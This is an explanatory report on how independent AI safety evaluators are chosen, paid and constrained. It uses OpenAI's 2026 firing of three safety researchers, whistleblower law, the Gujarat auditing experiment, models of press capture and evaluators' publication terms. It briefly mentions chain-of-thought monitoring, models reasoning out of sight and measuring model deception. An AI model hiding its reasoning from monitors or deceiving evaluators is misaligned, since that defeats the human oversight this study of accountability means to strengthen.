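On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. Both worried that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning out of sight.

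Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the most detailed account. On September 1 the technology site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security staff suspected that three researchers had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

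OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' published letter. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

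Korbak wrote that a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He said he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and had removed company secrets before sharing it.

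Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she later opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, so the reason for her dismissal is especially unclear. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

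The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the researchers after an internal investigation, and that contact with outsiders was at least part of the reason in Korbak's and Balesni's cases. They disagree about whether any secrets left the company, whether the rules were clear, and whether the researchers' campaigning influenced the decision. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate and might be unable to describe the evidence without harming the people involved or revealing the secret. It also admitted METR as an assessor six weeks later, after METR had hired Greenblatt, which is some evidence that it was not simply trying to cut off evaluators. But a company that wanted to punish troublesome researchers could make the same vague accusation, and outsiders cannot test it.

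The firings may also have been a mistake. Balesni said part of him wished the cause was just a badly run investigation, with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and set a November 13 deadline for a reply.

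Employees may become afraid whether or not OpenAI acted fairly. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a cautious employee who had seen OpenAI dismiss METR's main contact would probably hesitate to call METR. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the researchers' requests to keep working with outside auditors and preserve open discussion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it.

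The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, a request that would be easier to check. Anthropic's terms with METR show what such rules can look like. They exclude model architecture, the subject of the suspected leak at OpenAI, but even an employee who dislikes that exclusion knows about it before she speaks. Written rules would not settle what Apollo can do with what it hears from OpenAI's staff, since its agreement separately restricts publication of such conversations. They would at least let an employee answer Apollo's questions without guessing whether she could be fired for it.

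### Whistleblower laws for AI

Three laws or proposals deal with employees who report dangers from AI. They differ most in whom they protect and where those people may take their concerns.

| | Who has protection | What they can report | Authorised recipients | Journalists | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, or breaches of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, certain colleagues | No | No |
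| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Staff, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Internal channels and official authorities, with public disclosure in some cases | Under conditions | Only in special cases |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, superiors | No | No |

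California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the narrowest group of employees. An engineer who notices a dangerous test while working on something else may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she reports a violation of the law to the authorities. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, so OpenAI could not use an exit agreement like its old ones to keep a safety researcher from going to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

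The federal bill, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover far more people. Like SB 53, it would protect employees who report some serious dangers even if no law forbids them, whereas European protection depends on a suspected breach of law. The difference matters in a new field, where a company can do something reckless before legislators have thought to prohibit it.

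But unlike the two American texts, European law protects some disclosures to the public, including to the press. An employee can go public if she first reported the matter to an authority and it did not act by the deadline, usually three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authority is likely to ignore her report or expose her to retaliation. Some member states further protect people who speak to journalists.

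American legislators have a reason not to protect employees who talk to journalists, since a reporter may publish trade secrets and methods of attack that officials can be required to keep confidential. This reason applies much less to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer. An evaluator may also understand the problem better than a state attorney general's office, which has no particular expertise in how models behave.

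SB 53 would not protect Korbak and Balesni for talking to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is an authorised recipient. It might protect their complaints inside OpenAI if those complaints concerned a specific enough danger and the two researchers were covered employees under the act. If they showed that the complaints had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The outcome could therefore depend on how precisely they had described the danger to their managers, even if their conversations with evaluators were what had upset the company.

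An evaluator can promise an employee anonymity, just as a reporter can, but courts may not treat the two promises the same way. The best precedent is from 1998, when Microsoft tried to obtain two business professors' notes of confidential interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. A federal appeals court refused and held that academics researching a publication deserved protection similar to journalists'. An evaluator who plans to publish could make the same argument. It would help her much less before a grand jury, and it would not stop the employer from identifying the employee through its own records.

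European law lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed an evaluator, employees could report breaches to it with full legal protection. The developer would still choose the evaluator, but employees would know they were allowed to contact it.

None of these laws pays whistleblowers, although payment seemed to be the most effective incentive in the fraud study. The proposed federal act would offer reinstatement and double back pay to employees who suffer retaliation, which would compensate them for a loss but give them no reason to risk it. Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine would not help much while fines are so small. Thirty percent of the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation would be $300,000, much less than many researchers at these companies would lose by forfeiting their unvested stock.

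## Who pays and chooses the checker

Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud in the study by Dyck and colleagues lost that client within about a year. Auditors know this, so even an honest one may hesitate to write a harsh report. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can rehire one who writes a mild report and replace one who writes a harsh report. Most audit markets work this way, partly because the audited company is often the only party willing to pay. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the state's pollution regulator tried a different arrangement and measured the effects.

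### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The court added sensible safeguards. A firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports, but the plant still chose and paid the auditor.

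*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system whose reports the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed were unreliable when the study began. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

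The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
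3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look odd. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

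The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors do not explain the drop. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This may be because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. According to the regulator's records, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than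 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The average also depends on a few extreme plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them and there were too few plants to test each change separately. The changes may also work only in combination. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work. With re-checks alone, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still have good reason to be lenient. With random assignment alone, an auditor would still lose money by taking the measurements if they cost more than the fee. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution jumped when it began.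 But the bonus began for all the plants under the new system at once, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

A reformer who copied only part of the package would therefore be guessing at the effect. For example, a law could pay AI auditors from a public fund but let developers choose them, a combination the experiment did not test. Re-checking AI audits would also be harder. A second laboratory can measure the pollution from the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure how willing a model is to deceive people, so if two evaluators disagreed, it might not be clear which was wrong.

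### What it costs to silence the press

A politician usually cannot choose which reporters investigate him, but he may be able to pay their employers to drop the story. Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006) shows when this would be worthwhile for him.

In their model, a bad politician is in office and n news outlets have the same proof that he is bad. He will win re-election unless at least one outlet publishes it, and winning is worth r to him. The outlets that publish the story share audience revenue of a equally. He can privately offer each outlet a benefit in exchange for silence. Giving an outlet one unit of benefit costs him τ units, because he may have to hide the payment or disguise it as a favourable policy. This cost is probably low for a state-owned newspaper and high for one whose owner has no other business that the government could help.

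The condition for capture follows in four steps:

1. One published story informs every voter, so buying only some of the outlets is a waste of money. The politician buys all of them or none.
2. If he is buying all of them, an outlet that refuses will be the only one with the story. It will earn the whole of a instead of a share.
3. Each outlet will therefore accept nothing less than a, which costs him τa.
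4. Silencing all n outlets costs nτa, and he will pay this only if re-election is worth at least as much.

The politician therefore captures the press if

n ≤ r/(τa),

and leaves it alone if n is larger.

Suppose that re-election is worth 100 to the politician, the story is worth 10 to an outlet that has it alone, and τ is 2. Each outlet then costs him 20 to silence. He gains by silencing four outlets for 80, but silencing six would cost 120, more than re-election is worth. If all six published, each would earn only about 1.7, yet each can demand 10 for its silence. Competition protects the press because it reduces what an outlet earns from a story everyone prints, but not what it earns from a story it prints alone.

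If τ were 4 instead of 2, even three outlets would cost 120 to silence. A press with independent owners can therefore be hard to buy even if it is small. A larger audience also raises the price of silence, which seems to conflict with Herman and Chomsky's view that advertising makes newspapers serve the powerful. But advertising income could make the same newspaper both too expensive for a minister to buy and cautious about its advertisers.

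Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found a pattern that fits the model. Where the state had a large share of the newspaper market, the president or prime minister had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 elsewhere. Where the five largest newspaper companies had more than 75% of the market, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 elsewhere. Corruption was also worse in both groups. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a long-serving ruler has had more opportunity to take over newspapers or drive them out of business.

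### The bribes in Fujimori's Peru

Researchers seldom learn what a bribe cost. Peru is an exception because Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept receipts, made people sign contracts and filmed himself handing over the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid politicians, judges and the media between 1998 and 2000.

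| | How many he needed | Usual monthly bribe | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | Ten more votes, for a majority in a Congress of 120 | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | A majority of a court, such as three of the five Supreme Court judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, a rough estimate |
| Television channels | Every widely watched channel | Up to $1.5 million | More than $3 million |

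Any ten votes would give Montesinos a majority, so if one politician asked for too much, he could approach another. He persuaded twelve to change parties and paid five more to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. He could not replace one television channel with another, because a channel that refused could broadcast the story to millions of people however many of its competitors he had bought, as in Besley and Prat's model. One channel's contract gave him control of its news for $500,000 a month, including the right to review each day's programmes before they aired.

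Bribing television might have cost so much for other reasons. Owners of television channels were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. Television also reached nearly everyone, and McMillan and Zoido argue that people are much more likely to act against a government when they know everyone else has seen the same evidence. The bribes are consistent with the model, but they do not show how much of the price came from each channel's power to refuse.

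In the model, leaving one outlet free also makes all the other bribes pointless. Montesinos did not buy Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, or the serious newspapers *El Comercio* and *La República*. He said on tape that he did not care about a newspaper with a print run of 80,000. For a while this worked, because most Peruvians got their news from television. But in September 2000 two opposition congressmen obtained a video of him bribing a third, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford the subscription, the other channels began showing it too, and the government collapsed. Luis Iberico, one of the two congressmen, had been a television journalist until Montesinos paid another channel $50,000 to fire him and a colleague.

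A few more channels might not have protected Peru from media capture. Montesinos was paying the five private broadcasters an average of about $600,000 a month each, and his bookkeeper said that $8 million to $9 million was coming in every month, enough to pay about fourteen channels at that rate. Under Besley and Prat's condition, capture becomes too expensive when there are enough outlets, but a government that can steal on this scale may be able to afford many.

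A government may also be able to threaten media owners. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Peru's second-largest channel, said he turned down $19 million for a veto over its news. After the channel reported on torture by the secret police and on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship. Foreigners could not legally own a television channel, and a friendly judge handed control to shareholders who supported Montesinos. The government then faced protests in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives. In Besley and Prat's model, the politician can only offer rewards, but one who can also punish may not have to pay the full price.

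### Why numbers protect evaluators less

AI developers do not bribe evaluators, but they control access that evaluators need. Besley and Prat considered a version of their model in which the government cannot pay outlets and instead offers interviews to those that keep quiet about a scandal. Interviews cost the government nothing. It captures the press if an outlet would rather have an interview that every other outlet also gets than be the only one to publish the scandal.

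Suppose again that the scandal is worth 10 to an outlet that has it alone, and that interviews are worth 12 in total, divided among the outlets that get them. A single outlet would take the interview. With two outlets, each interview is worth only 6, so each outlet would rather publish the scandal. Having several outlets still protects the press, because an interview that every outlet gets is not worth much.

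Access to an AI developer does not lose value in this way when more evaluators have it. METR can study a training run just as well while Apollo studies something else at the same developer. If access is worth 12 to an evaluator however many others have it, and publishing a damaging finding is worth 10, the evaluator will keep quiet whether there are two evaluators or twenty.

There are also very few evaluators, and even fewer look at any one problem. In another extension of the model, outlets differ in how well they can investigate, and the politician has to buy only those that find the story. OpenAI's four assessors are studying different subjects, and in October METR was the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. If an assessor left something out of its report, probably nobody else could publish it. Having only one possible publisher would reduce the cost of silence in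 the first numerical example from 120 to 20.

A newspaper that loses access to the White House can still report on Congress, the courts and the rest of the country. But an evaluator of frontier models can work with only a handful of developers, and all of them can see how it treated the last one. This can influence the evaluator even if no developer makes an offer or a threat. For example, after the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood worried about discouraging future invitations, although OpenAI had apparently not asked them to consider this.

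This argument probably makes evaluators look weaker than they are, because it treats access as the main thing they want. Many of their staff could earn more at a developer but chose evaluation because they want to find and report dangers. If an evaluator's donors would leave once it started hiding things, publishing is worth much more to it than 10. Something similar may have protected *El Comercio*, which was financially healthy and had been controlled by one family for about a century. Developers also compete for a reputation for openness, so if one expelled an evaluator, a rival might welcome it, but this helps only if the rival has less to hide.

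### Reporters embedded with troops

Spending time together can influence a checker, as money and access can. People who live and work together tend to start seeing things the same way, and an embedded evaluator spends months with the people whose work she is judging. The best evidence on this probably comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Pentagon let more than 600 reporters travel with military units. The reporters slept beside the soldiers and depended on them for food, transport and protection. They agreed not to reveal such things as future operations, but the Pentagon's written rules barred commanders from withholding information merely because it was embarrassing.

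The Project for Excellence in Journalism, an American research group, examined 108 television reports by embedded journalists from the first days of the war. It found that 94% of them were mainly factual. Viewers saw soldiers fire their weapons, but none of the reports showed anyone being hit.

In 2004, Michael Pfau and colleagues compared stories in four large American newspapers by reporters embedded with troops and by other reporters. The embedded reporters wrote more favourably about the military and about individual soldiers, and more often described single events instead of the Iraq war as a whole. In 2009, the sociologist Andrew Lindner compared more than 700 articles from the first weeks of the war. Embedded reporters wrote mostly from the soldiers' point of view, while reporters based in Baghdad wrote much more about Iraqi civilians.

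These studies do not show that friendship caused the difference. A reporter in an armoured vehicle sees soldiers under fire but seldom sees the family in the house they fire at, so her stories would probably differ from those written in Baghdad even if she disliked every soldier she met. The military and the editors also did not assign reporters at random, and someone who asked to join a combat unit may already have admired soldiers.

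William Branigin of the *Washington Post* is an important exception. He was with an army unit on March 31, 2003, when its soldiers fired on a car full of civilians at a checkpoint near Najaf. The Pentagon said that seven people had died and that the soldiers had fired warning shots first. Branigin reported ten deaths, and he had heard the captain shout at his men that they had killed a family because they did not fire a warning shot soon enough. He could hear this only because he was with the unit, and being close to the soldiers did not stop him from reporting it.

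Evaluators inside a developer may have a similarly limited view. They will mostly meet safety researchers, who tend to be thoughtful and work hard under pressure, and they may start to judge the company by its safety team. They are less likely to meet customers who were harmed or the executive who set the launch date. Rotating evaluators between developers might keep them from becoming too loyal, but it would not show them what they had missed. Someone else has to look for that from outside, as the reporters in Baghdad did.

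### Accountants and rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen risked losing both if it challenged Enron's accounts. Its staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and the firm lost its clients and fell apart in 2002. In 2005, the Supreme Court overturned its conviction for obstructing justice.

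The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, required the lead audit partner to change every five years, and put auditors under the oversight of a private nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly. Congress did not, but the European Union later required companies to change firms, normally after ten years. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any country that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

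Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but since the 1970s the largest agencies have mostly charged the companies and banks that issue the debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to huge amounts of debt backed by risky mortgages. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

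Poor models of the housing market explain some of this, since an agency can be wrong without being biased. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that partly separate error from bias. In a 2011 paper, Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex mortgage-related securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The same year, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by companies probably had the most business to lose. This comes close to testing Herman and Chomsky's argument, and the result supports it.

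The reforms mostly left the payment system in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge a fee up front, so that a bank could no longer get a free preliminary opinion and pay only if it liked the answer. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new complex security, much like the random assignment in Gujarat. The final law told the SEC to study the idea and then adopt the Senate's version unless it found a better alternative, but the SEC never set up a board. The agencies argued that they would have less incentive to do assigned work well. That is a reasonable worry about assignment alone, but the engineering colleges' re-checks in Gujarat show one way to address it.

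### How AI evaluators are funded and chosen

METR takes no payment for evaluating AI companies' models and is funded by donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organisation TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). It now has commitments of about $71 million. With that much money, METR's survival would depend little on a developer's fee, so developers lack the most obvious way to put pressure on it.

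METR's *Why donate?* argues that independent funding has let METR choose its own research. One example is a randomised trial that found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to pay for that study.

But METR still takes things of value from developers. It has said that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free use of them, for research as well as evaluations. Several developers provide free use even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, admitted in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR could probably use its donations to pay for ordinary use of released models, but it could not buy access to unreleased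 ones, so refusing the free use would remove only part of its dependence on developers.

METR will also take donations from people who work at AI developers, as long as they are not senior decision-makers and their money makes up less than half of its funding. Those limits stop an executive from buying influence directly, but they still allow a large share of funding from developers' staff. If they applied to the full $71 million, up to about $35 million could come from people whose own wealth may depend on a developer's share price, though the actual amount may be very little. Some of METR's other supporters have more distant ties, since they work at Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. It would be unfair to assume that this affects METR's findings, but readers can judge such ties only if evaluators disclose them.

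Donations also create dependence. A donor who worries about AI may prefer an evaluator that finds alarming things, which would push its reports in the opposite direction from a developer's money. Evaluators funded by donations also have to compete with developers for staff. Barnes says that METR's recruitment is limited to some degree by how much money it can raise, because AI companies now pay so much. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at a developer next year has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it, which neither a ban on fees nor a rule about donations would remove.

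Accenture, which works with Anthropic on evaluation, has a much more direct commercial interest. The two also have a partnership to sell Anthropic's models to large companies. When they announced it in December 2025, they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, where its other services brought in more than the audit did. The Illinois audit law bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but courts may have to decide whether a joint sales business counts.

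Accenture's size makes it less dependent on Anthropic than METR is. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could lose Anthropic as a partner with hardly any effect on the firm, while METR would lose its best opportunity to study a developer from the inside. But the loss would matter to the individuals who run Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. Andersen was also a huge firm, with thousands of clients, but that mattered less to its Houston office than the fact that Enron was the office's largest client. A large firm that evaluates a business partner should at least keep its evaluators apart from its salespeople and pay the two groups separately.

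Transluce has an independence policy. Such a policy can stop an evaluator from taking money it should refuse, and publishing it lets outsiders notice if the evaluator breaks its own rules. But it binds only the evaluator, so OpenAI can still invite someone else next time. OpenAI must also approve each of the Transluce staff who take part in the November pilot. METR's refusal of fees has the same limitation. Evaluators have done a fair amount about who pays them but almost nothing about who chooses them, because they don't control that choice.

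Under a system like Gujarat's, AI developers would no longer choose their evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign evaluators, pay them a fixed fee and have a second team repeat some of the work. The cost would be small. One audit a year for each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost $6 million in total, at $1 million per audit, which is about the least that Brundage and colleagues expect a thorough one to cost. Having a second team repeat a fifth of the work at the same rate would bring the total to $7.2 million a year, about a tenth of METR's commitments.

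Finding evaluators to assign would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained to take the same measurements, and more volunteered than the researchers could use. Frontier AI has only a handful of serious evaluators, and their skills differ, so random assignment might send an interpretability expert to investigate a security breach. The outside body could instead choose from the evaluators qualified for each task and let the developer object for a stated reason, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest. If only two or three evaluators were qualified, the developer could often guess who would be chosen, but it could no longer reward an evaluator for a mild report by inviting her back.

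## Who controls what is published

Even an evaluator whom a developer neither chose nor pays will tell the public little if the developer can rewrite her report. American newspapers rarely have that problem because courts have made it very hard for officials to stop a story before it appears, and fairly hard for them to win damages over an honest mistake. Evaluators have the same freedom of speech as anyone else, but they usually have to sign away part of it before a developer gives them access.

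### The rule against prior restraint

In 1927 Jay Near and Howard Guilford launched the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused the police chief and other officials of protecting gangsters. It was also crudely antisemitic. Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge closed this one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution allows a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, only in exceptional cases, such as to stop a wartime report of when troop ships will sail.

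Hughes thought newspapers should be liable for libel, and officials could still sue after publication. But a jury in a libel case can read the article and consider what harm it did, while a judge who bans an article before publication has to guess at the harm. The public also can't easily object to losing information it has never seen.

Richard Nixon's administration tested the rule in 1971. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, gave most of it to the *New York Times*. The newspaper published three instalments before the government obtained a court order to stop it. On June 30 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, wanted proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

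Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication, and that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment.

### Libel and actual malice

Officials who cannot ban a newspaper may still be able to ruin it with lawsuits. In March 1960 the *New York Times* printed a full-page advertisement in which supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. described how police in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated civil-rights protesters. The advertisement named the wrong song at a student protest, overstated how often police had arrested King, and made a few other mistakes. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued although the advertisement did not name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000.

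The Supreme Court unanimously overturned a libel award against the newspaper in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Justice William Brennan wrote that a public official can win damages for a false statement about his official conduct only if he proves "actual malice". Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite. The Court later extended the standard to other public figures.

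Brennan's reason was that people who argue about public affairs inevitably get some things wrong. If a reporter gets each fact right 98% of the time, the chance of at least one error in a story with 20 facts is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

A newspaper that had to pay damages for every factual error about a public official would drop many true stories because it could not prove every detail in court. Under New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), officials who sue for defamation must therefore prove that the newspaper knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard is hard on officials defamed through carelessness, since they get nothing without that proof. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have both urged the Supreme Court to reconsider it.

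### Lawsuits that exhaust critics

The actual malice standard protects only defendants who can afford to reach a verdict. A company can file a claim it expects to lose and still silence a critic who runs out of money first. George Pring and Penelope Canan, two professors at the University of Denver, named such cases strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs. For example, a critic facing a $100,000 claim with a 5% chance of success would lose $5,000 in damages on average. But if her defence would cost $150,000, she saves far more by deleting the article on the first day.

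Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who investigated corruption, was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation) and gave its members until May 2026 to put it into national law. The directive lets judges dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant must show that the claim should proceed. Courts can also make an abusive claimant pay the defendant's costs and a penalty. But the directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so a mayor who sues a local reporter in the country where they both live may face no new obstacle unless national legislators extended these protections to domestic cases.

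In 2025 OpenAI put legal pressure on some of its critics without suing them. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits, including several that had criticised the plan. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home demanding his private messages about California's SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

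OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who ran a competing AI company, was behind the criticism. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and argued that it was fair to ask who funded such groups. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk had funded their groups. OpenAI's question about money was reasonable, since a critic's funding matters for the same reasons an evaluator's does. But an interest in funding doesn't explain why OpenAI needed to know what the critics had written about a state bill or which journalists they had talked to.

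Anti-SLAPP laws would have done little to help the nonprofits. These laws mainly let a judge dismiss a weak claim, and a subpoena to someone outside the lawsuit isn't a claim against her. She still has to pay a lawyer to answer it, and people who expect her to hand over their messages may stop writing to her.

### What evaluators sign

American courts generally enforce promises not to publish something. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review. He then published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not argue in court that the book revealed classified information. In 1980 the Supreme Court still made him give up all his earnings from the book because he had broken his agreement.

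An evaluator who broke a confidentiality agreement with a private developer probably could not rely on *Near* or *Sullivan* for protection, even though the developer is not the CIA. Her right to publish depends mostly on what she signed. The table compares six sets of terms, drawn from the evaluators' own announcements and from press reports (mostly by Reuters).

| | Who approves the text | What the developer may redact | Whether the evaluator may disclose redactions | Who sees the full report |
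|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | In effect anything, since it can refuse approval | Only with Anthropic's approval | At least Anthropic |
| Anthropic, middle tier | The evaluator | Passages that Anthropic requires the evaluator to remove | Yes, and may challenge them publicly | At least Anthropic |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | METR | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Yes, and may challenge them without revealing the content | At least Anthropic |
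| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and may explain how they affect its conclusions | At least OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results about internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | OpenAI and its foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
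| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood, for a broad summary only | Sensitive information | No | OpenAI |

Apollo plans two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish claims based on conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

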